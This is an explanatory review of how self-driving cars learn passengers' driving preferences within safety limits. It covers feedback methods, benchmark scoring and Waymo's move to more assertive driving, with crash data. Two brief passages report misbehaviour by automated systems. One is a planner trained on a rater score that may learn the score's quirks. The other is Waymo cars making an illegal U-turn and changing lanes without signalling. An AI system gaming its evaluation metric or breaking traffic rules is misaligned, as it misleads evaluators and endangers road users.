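The researchers report that the method converged to a preferred style and that the data support the idea of personal styles. But with only three participants, the study shows that the method can work, not how often it would work or how much people's preferences vary. A label also doesn't identify what caused it. A passenger who complains in a bend may dislike the cornering force or may be worried about a wall close to the window. A lower acceleration limit would address the worry about the wall only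 indirectly.

Passengers can show how uncomfortable they feel by holding a button that measures force and pressing harder as their discomfort grows. The software can relate the force to what the car was doing, such as its gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap was closing. It then fits a smooth curve, on the assumption that comfort doesn't swing back and forth when the gap changes by a metre or two. The car learns to drive in ways that the curve predicts will cause little pressing.

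Some people press harder than others, so the software has to scale each person's presses separately. It also has to allow for reaction time. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes and a passenger presses one second later, the car has already moved about 20 metres. If the software links the press to the moment it was made, it may penalise the gentle end of the stop instead of the sharp beginning.

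A car that minimises pressure alone could also learn to follow dangerously closely, because a passenger who enjoys short gaps will not press the button even when the gap is too short for an emergency stop. The objective therefore needs a separate safety term or constraint. A display can show the passenger that the car is already as close as safety allows, which may make the remaining delay less annoying. If the presses then stop, the passenger may feel better or may have concluded that complaining is pointless.

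### Interventions at the wheel

In a car with driver assistance, people already give feedback whenever they press a pedal or change the set speed. These interventions happen in real situations and take little extra effort. However, they show how the driver corrected the car, which can differ from what the driver wanted. For example, someone who notices late that the car is too slow often presses the accelerator too hard.

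*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a Porsche-led project that controls only the car's speed, using a map of the road ahead. Earlier research had found that drivers intervene consistently in certain places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not in similar ones, so the system learns a speed for each place.

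Suppose the car is driving at 70 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator from the 200-metre mark to the 300-metre mark, reaching 80. The software treats the correction as late and moves its start back by half its length, to the 150-metre mark, but never by more than the distance the car covers in 3 seconds. It then averages the driver's speed with the car's own, which gives 75 km/h where the driver did 80, and smooths the result. If the driver pushes the car to 80 again on the next trip, the new speed there is 77.5. The software copies changes to the set speed without averaging them.

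Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tested the system on a 4.5-kilometre rural road in a moving simulator. They used the ordinary version first, then the version that learned.

| | Ordinary version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |

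All three differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants were happier with the speed of the learning version. This is good evidence that drivers like a car that remembers their corrections, but weaker evidence for the particular way of adjusting them, because the study did not include a version that only replayed what the driver had done. Much of the fall in interventions came from set-speed changes, which the learning version carried over to the next drive and no longer counted. Participants also took the tests in a fixed order, so they had more practice by the time they used the learning version.

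Six people were less satisfied overall with the learning version. Several drivers preferred its speeds but gave the ordinary version a higher overall rating, because the learning version did not show the reasons for its behaviour. It could display a limit of 70 km/h and drive faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. It also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest working out the reason for each intervention and learning only from interventions that a driver repeats.

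Turning corrections into comparisons can also help. *ChairNav* (2026) treats each takeover of a powered wheelchair as a sign that the user preferred their own path to the wheelchair's. With these preferences, the average error in predicting the user's path was 0.161 metres, compared with 0.208 metres when training used the same takeovers without them. On general driving, the error rose slightly after personalisation, from 0.213 to 0.237 metres.

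### Learning from the next few moments

Human interventions often prevent the situations the car most needs to learn about. If a supervisor steers away from a parked van early, the car gets no practice driving close to it. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to fill this gap with predicted situations.

Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. The car proposes an action, such as steering slightly to the right.
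2. The software predicts where the car would be at each of the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept doing that.
3. The supervisor sees the predicted path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.
4. The software records that the supervisor's action was better than the car's, both now and in the first few predicted positions.
5. The car trains on these preferences and also copies the supervisor's actions.

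Training uses the comparison formula in a new form. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the car's software would choose action *a* in a given situation. The modelled probability that the supervisor's action wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log π(supervisor's action) − log π(car's action)))),

where *β* is 0.1. Training raises this value, so the car becomes more likely to choose the supervisor's action and less likely to choose its own. There is no separate objective to learn first.

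The method assumes that the same correction would still be right a few moments later. Steering left may be a good way to avoid the van for the next 0.4 seconds, but after a full second it could put the car in the oncoming lane. Using more predicted positions covers more of the situations the car will meet but makes the assumed corrections less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. Four positions worked best in the driving task.

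The experiments tested PPL with a human supervisor in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the car had to reach its destination in heavy traffic. They compared PPL with behaviour cloning and several methods that learn from a supervisor, including Thrifty-DAgger, which automatically determines when to request help, and PVP, which learns from interventions without adding predicted positions.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Successful trips in testing |
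|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 of 10,000 | 45% |
| PVP | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

The whole PPL experiment took 12 minutes. Behaviour cloning copied a driver who nearly always succeeded, but its result shows how badly copying can fail when the car meets situations outside its recordings.

In further tests, a trained network replaced the human supervisor. PPL succeeded on 81% of trips, compared with 42% when it only copied corrections and 4% when it used only the preferences. Success fell only to 78% with a cruder forecast that assumed all other traffic stood still. PPL also did better than the other methods at wiping a table and fitting a metal ring over a peg with a simulated robot arm, again with a network as the supervisor.

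These are strong results for learning quickly, but the car still failed about one trip in four after training with a person. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the right action, and they ran every test in simulation. The interventions mostly taught the car not to crash or leave the road, which everyone wants, so the experiment gives little evidence about learning preferences that vary between people, such as how quickly to take a bend.

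### Whether the features capture what matters

Learning the weights cannot make up for a missing feature. In the driving studies by Sadigh and colleagues, none of the five features measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a rider cared only about smoothness, the software could only fit weights for speed, lane position and the other features to their answers, even after hundreds of questions.

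In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues tested how much a short list of features leaves out. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them, then 75 standard test questions. The basic model used four features: lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. Adding a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned from each person's answers, improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the basic model already predicted best.

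Engineers can therefore use the software to search for features they forgot. But the network can only combine the measurements it receives, which here were the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. A learned feature is also harder to inspect. For one participant, the learned feature fell steeply when the car pointed slightly away from straight ahead, but unlike the hand-written feature, it did not penalise facing backwards more than facing sideways. A car using such a feature would need other safeguards.

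### Whether a choice on a screen matches a feeling in the car

In most comparison studies, people watch small cars move on a screen, seen from above. They can't feel jolts, so they may prefer the faster of two drives because it doesn't look unpleasant.

Active methods can make this worse by generating strange questions. Katz and colleagues show one where people must choose between a car that crashes repeatedly into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would help separate candidate weights but reveal little about ordinary driving preferences. They therefore built questions from paths that were each optimal for some plausible set of weights.

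The best approach is to match the method to the preference. Comparing drives on a screen suits choices people can see, such as which lane to take or when to overtake, while labels or interventions in a moving vehicle suit acceleration and braking. For other preferences, researchers could ask people to compare two drives on a screen and then have them ride through both. If people prefer the same drive both times, screen comparisons are good enough for that kind of manoeuvre, though the final check still has to be done in a real car.

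### Whether tastes stay the same

A person's driving preferences can change from trip to trip. A passenger in a hurry may want a faster ride than usual, and many drivers lose patience behind a slow vehicle. If the software uses a single set of weights that averages these preferences, the car may be too slow when the passenger is in a hurry and too rough at other times.

Basu proposes learning several sets of weights for each person, and rules for how the person switches between them as traffic changes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a user study of this idea. The two sets of weights learned for each person pointed in similar directions and differed only slightly in size. People differed more from each other, at least in how much they cared about keeping to the middle of the lane and away from the road edge, but they largely agreed about speed and avoiding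 collisions.

This suggests that one set of weights may be enough for many situations. But people in a simulator have no reason to hurry, so the study probably missed one of the main reasons preferences change. A car could ask at the start of a trip whether the passenger is in a hurry, which takes one question, while learning a second set of weights could take dozens of comparisons.

Preference-tuned driving models, such as the one in *Drive My Way* (2026), accept spoken or written instructions for the same purpose.

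### Whether people can judge rare dangers

The hardest assumption to defend is that people's feedback reflects risks they have never experienced. Suppose a car follows so closely that it crashes once every 100,000 kilometres. A passenger who rates fifty 10-kilometre trips has only a 0.5% chance of being in a crash. Nearly all passengers will therefore see no accident, and many will label the driving comfortable. More ratings from the same trips would only increase the software's statistical confidence that the gap is fine.

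Synthetic questions can show people events that recordings rarely contain. Sadigh gives the example of a choice between two bad outcomes, which a driver might never face. People can say which outcome is worse, but they cannot tell from a video whether an approach leads to that outcome once in a thousand trips or once in a million, and the right choice may depend on that frequency.

The methods can also misjudge dangers that people judge correctly. For example, both models trained on answers from the *Reasonable Crowd* study ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

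A better approach is to estimate the probability of harm from crash data, tests and physics, let regulators or the public decide how much risk is acceptable, and let passengers choose only among paths that meet that limit. Their feedback can determine whether the car takes a bend at 9.5 or 10 metres per second, but not whether it keeps enough distance to stop.

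## Adjustable driving styles within safety limits

A passenger who tells a car "I'm late" wants it to set off sooner, follow more closely or corner harder. Each of these reduces the car's safety margin, and passengers can't judge how much reduction is safe. A car that accepts such requests needs a way to keep them within safety limits.

Designers can weight safety alongside speed and comfort in the objective, train the system to learn a safety limit from separate feedback, or use a fixed check to reject unsafe paths that a learned planner proposes.

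### What "I'm late" changes

Take a car waiting behind a parked van while another car approaches in the oncoming lane. If the waiting car pulls out now, the time to collision will fall to 2 seconds.

*Drive My Way* describes a system that puts safety in a weighted sum:

score = *w*ₛ × safety + *w*ₑ × efficiency + *w*꜀ × comfort.

The safety score is 1 if the time to collision stays at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score is exp(−*α* × difference between actual and preferred speed), so it is 1 at the preferred speed. The comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. A large language model such as GPT-5 reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes the weights, the threshold, the preferred speed and the comfort limits. Experts review these proposals, and the car trains on the resulting scores.

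An invented example shows what a late passenger could change. It sets the preferred speed at 10 metres per second and *α* at 0.2, and leaves out comfort.

| Setting | Score for pulling out | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: both weights 0.35, threshold 3 s | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Late: efficiency 0.5, safety 0.25, threshold 3 s | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Late: both weights 0.35, threshold 1.5 s | 0.70 | 0.40 |

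Either change is enough to make the car pull out. The lower threshold is harder to notice, because the same 2-second pass now counts as fully safe. In *Drive My Way*, an aggressive instruction changes both. *Drive My Way* caps the values for each style, which limits the trade-off but doesn't rule it out.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, keep safety apart from preference. People compare pairs of short drives by how well each gets the task done. In a separate session, they label each drive safe or unsafe. The method, PreSa, makes the preferred drives more likely, using a version of the comparison model, subject to a condition:

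average probability of predicting the safety label correctly ≥ *δ*.

A drive counts as predicted "safe" if training has made it more likely than the average drive, and "unsafe" if training has made it less likely. When the average falls below *δ*, the software automatically puts more weight on the labels.

PreSa does not let passengers adjust the driving style, so a hurried style would need separate training. A hurried person's choices could then change which drives the car prefers, but not the labels or *δ*. Gong and colleagues first state the safety condition for every drive, then relax it to the average for training, so a system can meet it and still be unsafe. For example, suppose *δ* is 0.9, 99 of 100 drives have a probability of 0.91, and one dangerous drive has a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.902, so the system passes even though it has learned to favour the dangerous drive.

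A safety check can veto any maneuver that breaks a fixed limit, regardless of the passenger's preferences. Waymo's validation layer works this way, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) could supply the limit. If the check requires a time to collision of at least 3 seconds, it blocks a 2-second pass however late the passenger is. A car set to a hurried style takes a 3.5-second opening, while one set to a patient style may wait for a 6-second opening. The passenger's preference affects only how much margin the car keeps above the limit. This holds as long as the preference can't change the limit and the sensors locate the oncoming car correctly.

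Only the weighted sum lets a request trade safety for speed directly. A learned limit can allow a dangerous action by mistake, and a veto can do so if its rule or its information about the road is wrong.

### Four systems in simulation

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) trains a car in the CARLA simulator with adjustable weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The method estimates the future reward for each objective separately, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards into one total. It also trains on many combinations of weights, so a passenger can change them during a trip without retraining the car.

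The core reward includes penalties for collisions, leaving the road and speeding, and the passenger can't adjust it. The passenger can still adjust the other rewards that are traded off against it. At full weight, matching the target speed earns up to 1.75 points per step, or 17.5 points a second. Hitting a fixed object deducts 8.5 points plus an amount for the force of the impact, and ending the drive deducts another 5. As with the lenient objectives described earlier, the main deterrent is losing the points the car could have earned during the rest of the trip.

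The weights changed the driving as intended. Jerk fell significantly as the comfort weight rose. On a right turn at a T-junction, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the aggressive setting and at 0.9 m/s² with the comfortable one. Participants in the Delft simulator would have called anything above about 1.9 m/s² "terrible".

Safety was poor. The system completed 57% of its routes' length on average across ten trained cars and 540 combinations of weights. It hit something about every two minutes, if Surmann and colleagues measured time in seconds. They don't report crash rates by style, so it is unclear whether the fixed core kept the aggressive setting as safe as the comfortable one. They compared the system only with versions that used other camera inputs or image-processing networks, and nobody rated the rides.

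*Drive My Way* starts from an existing driving model, SimLingo, and learns small corrections to its speed and steering. It also learns each person's long-term style, using recordings of thirty people driving twenty CARLA scenarios and their answers to a questionnaire about their driving. The tests of spoken-style instructions used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, and ended a route at the first collision. The driving score below combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. StyleDrive is an earlier method with three fixed styles.

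| System and instruction | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, aggressive | 78.6 | 65.8% | 18.6 | 7.7 m/s |
| SimLingo, conservative | 78.2 | 65.6% | 27.0 | 7.2 m/s |
| StyleDrive, aggressive | 75.7 | 60.9% | 16.8 | 7.2 m/s |
| StyleDrive, conservative | 77.0 | 62.0% | 23.7 | 6.8 m/s |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights, aggressive | 82.2 | 71.0% | 15.9 | 7.9 m/s |
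| Drive My Way, fixed weights, conservative | 81.5 | 71.1% | 21.9 | 7.8 m/s |
| Drive My Way, aggressive | 79.5 | 67.4% | 21.6 | 7.7 m/s |
| Drive My Way, conservative | 82.7 | 71.6% | 34.6 | 6.2 m/s |

With fixed weights, the instruction made almost no difference to the success rate. When the instruction could also change the weights, the aggressive car's success rate was 4.2 percentage points lower than the conservative car's, a difference of about nine routes out of 220. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so some of these failures may have been minor, but the pattern is as expected from a weighted sum.

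In emergency braking, when an aggressive instruction was added to the learned styles of four drivers, one car's driving score fell from 95.1 to 84.0, and the other three lost about 1 to 2 points each. Each score is based on only three routes.

Ten evaluators used recordings to compare each of the four drivers' own driving with the car's imitation of it. Their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for Surmann's method using weights derived from the same drivers.

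Five evaluators also rated how well short clips matched a conservative, neutral or aggressive instruction. In all four types of scene, two of the five gave Drive My Way its highest mark for the conservative clip, two for the aggressive clip and one for the neutral clip. Ratings of how well a car follows instructions shouldn't split so neatly by person, so the evaluators were probably also marking the style they liked. The criteria partly allowed this, because they included comfort and perceived safety.

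*STAGE* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the passenger a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The system imitates people who drove in the MetaDrive simulator with a steering wheel and pedals and deliberately varied their style. It learns where to place each recorded action on the slider from comparisons made by a formula instead of people. An action counts as more aggressive if the car is faster or uses more throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, an action also counts as more aggressive if the car is closer to that vehicle or further from the lane line.

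STAGE therefore has neither a safety limit nor a safety term that a late passenger's hurry could outweigh. Moving the slider up selects a driving style that the formula defines partly by closeness to other cars. The recorded driving is the only restraint on that style, and the paper's example of varied driving includes turning left across oncoming traffic without slowing down.

In 20 random scenes, STAGE safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 51.0% for plain behaviour cloning, 78.6% for a version with three fixed styles, and 83.4% for the best system without style control. An expert human driver completed all of it. Results varied so much between scenes that STAGE's lead over the best system without style control could be chance. The single average also doesn't show how safety changes as the slider moves. STAGE braked less often and used lighter throttle than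 systems that had not learned style, which suggests a smoother ride, but no passengers rated it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same slider position can feel aggressive in one scene and timid in another, so a driver may have to keep adjusting it.

PreSa has the best evidence of a safety limit that works, though the limit does not always hold. In nine MetaDrive tasks with computer-generated feedback, its average safety cost was 0.51 against a limit of 1, and it met the limit in every task. An adapted version of Safe RLHF, which learns separate models of reward and cost before optimising against them, averaged 1.25. In simulators with robots instead of cars, PreSa exceeded the limit in several tasks.

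Gong and colleagues also trained it on human feedback in a simple traffic simulator called Highway. Evaluators then watched drives without knowing which method produced each one.

| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| One overall preference, no safety labels | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% |

The useful comparison is with the middle row, where people gave one overall verdict that could mix safety with everything else. The car trained on those verdicts was less safe than PreSa and completed its tasks less well. But the test used only ten drives per method in each of three runs, so the gap between 85% and 77% may be about five drives. PreSa also drove unsafely in 15% of drives, which would be intolerable on a street. The study did not measure comfort.

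Wrong labels also weaken the limit. In one simulated drone task, flipping 20% of the safety labels raised the safety cost from 0.72 to 1.2, which is above the limit. Passengers who never see the rare crash would mislabel unsafe drives as safe, and such one-sided errors could do more harm than random ones.

### How benchmarks score comfort

Researchers often compare planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes a planned path of about four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its original score as

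no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on either multiplied term makes the whole score zero, whereas the terms in brackets can make up for each other. A planner that fails the comfort test can therefore offset the loss by gaining 40 percentage points of progress.

According to *MORE* (2026), the comfort score measures only whether acceleration and jerk stay within set bounds. All eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined scored at least 99.9%, so the score can't show which of them gives a more comfortable ride.

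*CodeWAM* (2026) describes two comfort tests in the second version of NAVSIM. "History comfort" joins the planned path to the car's recorded motion, so a jolt when the new plan takes over counts against the plan. "Extended comfort" compares plans made from successive observations and fails a car whose plan keeps changing. Together, the two tests make up a quarter of the weighted part of the score.

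The new version also waives a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. That is reasonable when the driver braked hard for a child, but the waiver also applies when the driver caused a jolt by looking away.

### Waymo's human-rated paths

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that NAVSIM weights comfort and progress too heavily for emergencies, when a car may have to swerve to avoid a falling scooter. They released 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of Waymo's cars in situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as furniture in the road or cyclists losing control.

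For each situation, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and grade them. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, such as hesitating. An over-cautious path therefore loses points, which many older scores don't account for. Under the written rules, a near miss loses as much as a path with both needless braking and hesitation. Raters may deduct more when faults combine. Smoothness is not a separate criterion, although raters do mark down sudden braking. Guan and colleagues warn that such labels depend on the instructions raters get and on how the scene is presented.

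A system earns a rating by planning a path close to one that the raters graded. The software compares the two paths' positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, a path gets the full rating if it is within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways of the graded path at the 3-second mark. Beyond these limits, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the tolerance, but never below 4.

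A rough ride can fall within these tolerances. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second and then speeds up again just as hard, it ends up only 1 metre behind where it would have been. The raters would mark down such a path if they saw it, but the automatic score would rate it the same as a smooth one.

### Do the scores agree?

The simplest way to grade a planner is to measure the average distance between its path and the recorded car's path. Xu and colleagues plotted this distance against the rater score for 19 systems and found only a mild correlation. One of the systems closest to the recorded driving had a lower rater score than most others.

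*FROST-Drive* (2026) shows the opposite case. It came third on Waymo's rater score, with 7.86, but had the largest distance error of the six systems listed, at 3.57 metres over five seconds. The top-rated system scored 8.04 with an error of 2.65 metres. The FROST-Drive researchers expected this because they had trained their system on the rater score itself. Its high rating is therefore weaker evidence of good driving, since a system trained on a score can learn the score's quirks as well as what it is meant to measure.

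*HERMES* (2026) reports a higher rater score for the Dream-VLA system than for AutoVLA, 7.17 against 6.94, but a much larger distance error over three seconds. Small differences in rater score are unreliable, because AutoVLA's own score varies between papers. Xu and colleagues list it at 7.56, which is 0.62 higher than in *HERMES*. Some leading systems are much closer together than that, with scores of 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published results listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026).

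Rule-based scores agree better than distance from recorded driving with tests in which the car drives a whole route and its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its score tracked such tests more closely than an older score did, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation for the extended version. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores of eight systems, where 1 would be an identical order. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions, probably because all eight systems scored above 97% on collisions. Among seven systems, distance from recorded driving had a correlation of −0.36 with the Bench2Drive score, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and that could be due to chance.

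But both scores follow rules that engineers wrote, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people want. *DriveCritic* (2025) argues that NAVSIM's extended score does not account for context. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests scoring methods on 862 pairs of paths, but GPT-4 picked the preferred path in each pair and people only verified its choices. The researchers also removed ambiguous pairs, where tastes differ most. The *Reasonable Crowd* study used people's own choices, and its hand-written rules matched them on about four pairs in five.

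A developer can't use a single metric to judge whether a "hurried" style is acceptable. Metrics that score similarity to recorded driving penalise any style that differs from the recorded driver's. Rule-based scores can detect when a car breaks a safety limit, but they barely measure comfort. Human raters notice needless hesitation, but Waymo's raters graded paths on a screen and didn't ride in the car.

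### The case against a veto

A safety check that can veto the planner's paths may bring back the excessive caution that learned planners were meant to avoid. If the check is based on worst-case behaviour by other road users, the car may still wait whichever driving style the passenger chooses. The check can also make the ride rougher by repeatedly interrupting the planner's paths.

None of the four systems has a separate veto, so the evidence on this point is indirect. PreSa shows that a stricter limit lowers the reward by an amount that depends on the task. In the drone task, raising *δ* from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward by only a tenth. In a task with a rolling ball, the same change cut the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward by almost half.

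Wang and colleagues report that SafeDrive, a planner with detailed safety reasoning, came third of eight systems on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the lower ranking to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their data don't support this explanation well. The version of Bench2Drive they used scores slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that ranked below it there but above it on Bench2Drive. It may have lost points on Bench2Drive through errors that build up over a whole route.

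The way a benchmark scores slow driving can affect results more than the driving itself. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 73.9 on the version of Bench2Drive without a penalty for slowness and 65.9 on the version with it. A developer who tested a veto under only one version could misjudge how much it reduces performance.

In the Shanghai tests of RSS, a version with shorter gaps drove faster and more comfortably, which suggests that the rule's over-caution comes largely from its parameter values.

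A more practical way to avoid abrupt interventions is to build the safety check's limit into the planner. Suppose the check enforces a fixed minimum gap and the car is closing on the one ahead at 2 metres per second. If the planner doesn't account for the limit, the car reaches it still closing at that speed, and the check brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second. A planner that accounts for the limit can start slowing 4 metres earlier, at 0.5 m/s² over four seconds, which the Delft participants would have rated "good". The check then has to act only when something unexpected happens, such as another car cutting in.

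Developers can also count how often the safety check overrides each style. If it overrides the "hurried" setting far more often than the ordinary one, the planner has learned a style that exceeds the safety limit, and the passenger gets extra jolts while arriving hardly any sooner.

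## Assertive driving on public roads

During 2025, Waymo made its robotaxis drive more assertively. Chris Ludwick, the manager who explained why they now cross double lines, told Bindley that the company wanted "confidently assertive" cars. He said Waymo could not expand in a city as busy as San Francisco without such cars, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

David Margines, another product director at Waymo, made the stronger claim that the new behaviour gets people where they are going a bit faster and, according to Waymo's data, also makes the cars safer. "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable," he told the San Francisco Chronicle. The local news site SFist, which reported the claim, said it had not seen the data.

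### What people in San Francisco noticed

The regular rider who once sat behind a double-parked car for several minutes told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown. She now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better. But they pass closer to other cars than a human would, and some of these passes have alarmed her.

A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end in a crosswalk. SFist says most human drivers also start early at crosswalks, even if it is technically illegal. William Riggs, an engineering professor who has been documenting the changes, also saw more anticipation and assertiveness on a ride with the Chronicle.

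In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno were discussing how Waymos had begun to drive more like people when a Waymo made a U-turn in front of them, despite a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. Bindley also describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

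These accounts show that people noticed the change, but not how often the cars drove badly. They also mix different kinds of behaviour. Crossing a junction alongside another car may be usefully assertive, since nobody has to react to avoid harm. An illegal U-turn and an unsignalled lane change are bad driving, and failing to signal also makes a car harder to predict.

### Whether assertive cars are more predictable

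Margines argues that assertive cars behave as other drivers expect, and that cars that behave as expected have fewer crashes. The first claim is plausible when a car would otherwise hesitate. For example, most drivers might turn right when they see a six-second gap in traffic, while a robotaxi waits for a nine-second gap. When a seven-second gap appears, the driver behind may assume the robotaxi has gone, look left for their own gap and roll into the back of the robotaxi. Goodall's finding that test cars were hit from behind unusually often while stopped fits this explanation, although he could not establish the cause.

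But people also form expectations about particular kinds of car. San Franciscans had learned over years that Waymos wait, and the pedestrian in the crosswalk was startled by a move he might have expected from a human driver. If he was startled because he expected a Waymo to wait, then changing how the cars drive made them less predictable for a while, and people in newly served cities may not have the same problem.

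The second step, from predictability to safety, can fail too. A driver who always speeds past a school is predictable but still dangerous. Predictability helps only if other people have the time and room to act on their predictions.

Waymo could test both steps by running a cautious and an assertive version of its software in the same city at the same time, assigning cars to each at random. It could then count how often other drivers brake hard, swerve or hit the car from behind. Counting only injury crashes would take too long. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each version would need to drive more than 500 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Other drivers brake hard far more often, so counting those events could give an answer much sooner. Waymo has published no such comparison.

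### What Waymo's crash figures cover

Waymo's latest comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own crash data comes from the reports it must file with the federal government. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

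| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash between vehicles | 88 | 169 | −48% |

(The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.)

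The human figure for reported injuries is corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but it doesn't show whether assertive driving contributed. The totals combine miles from before and after the change, and Waymo breaks them down by city and crash type but not by software version or driving style. Over the same period, the company also entered new cities and introduced new vehicles.

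Comparing older and newer totals doesn't settle whether the assertive style affects safety either. In December 2025, Waymo told Bindley that it had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 100 million miles, and the reduction is now 95%. But the new figure is based on three crashes, which is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. A large deterioration is unlikely, though. About 170 million of the miles are newer than those in the earlier total, and there would probably have been more than three serious crashes if the assertive style had made them several times as common.

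The insurance institute's study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The study can't isolate the effect of driving style because its data end in 2024. Waymo's own comparison now shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the difference between the two San Francisco figures shouldn't be attributed to the assertive style, because the studies count different crashes and adjust the human figures differently.

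An effect of assertive driving might be easiest to see in front-to-rear crashes, since hesitation should do the most harm there. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest reduction in the table. If assertive cars are easier to predict, the rate at which other drivers rear-end them should have fallen since 2025. But Waymo's summary doesn't give the rate by year, or separate crashes in which the Waymo was rear-ended from those in which it struck the vehicle ahead.

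Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so this keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes some of the harm a badly placed car can do. For example, when a Waymo stopped on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, the vehicles that crashed were an SUV and a pickup truck trying to get past it.

### Cars that stopped in the way

Complaints about stalled cars continued after the software became more assertive. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. Each request may have been a reasonable precaution, but so many came at once that the answers were late, leaving cars standing in the road.

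*Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which an empty Waymo was in the way of emergency crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building. Police body-camera video shows a deputy constable having to get in and drive it away.

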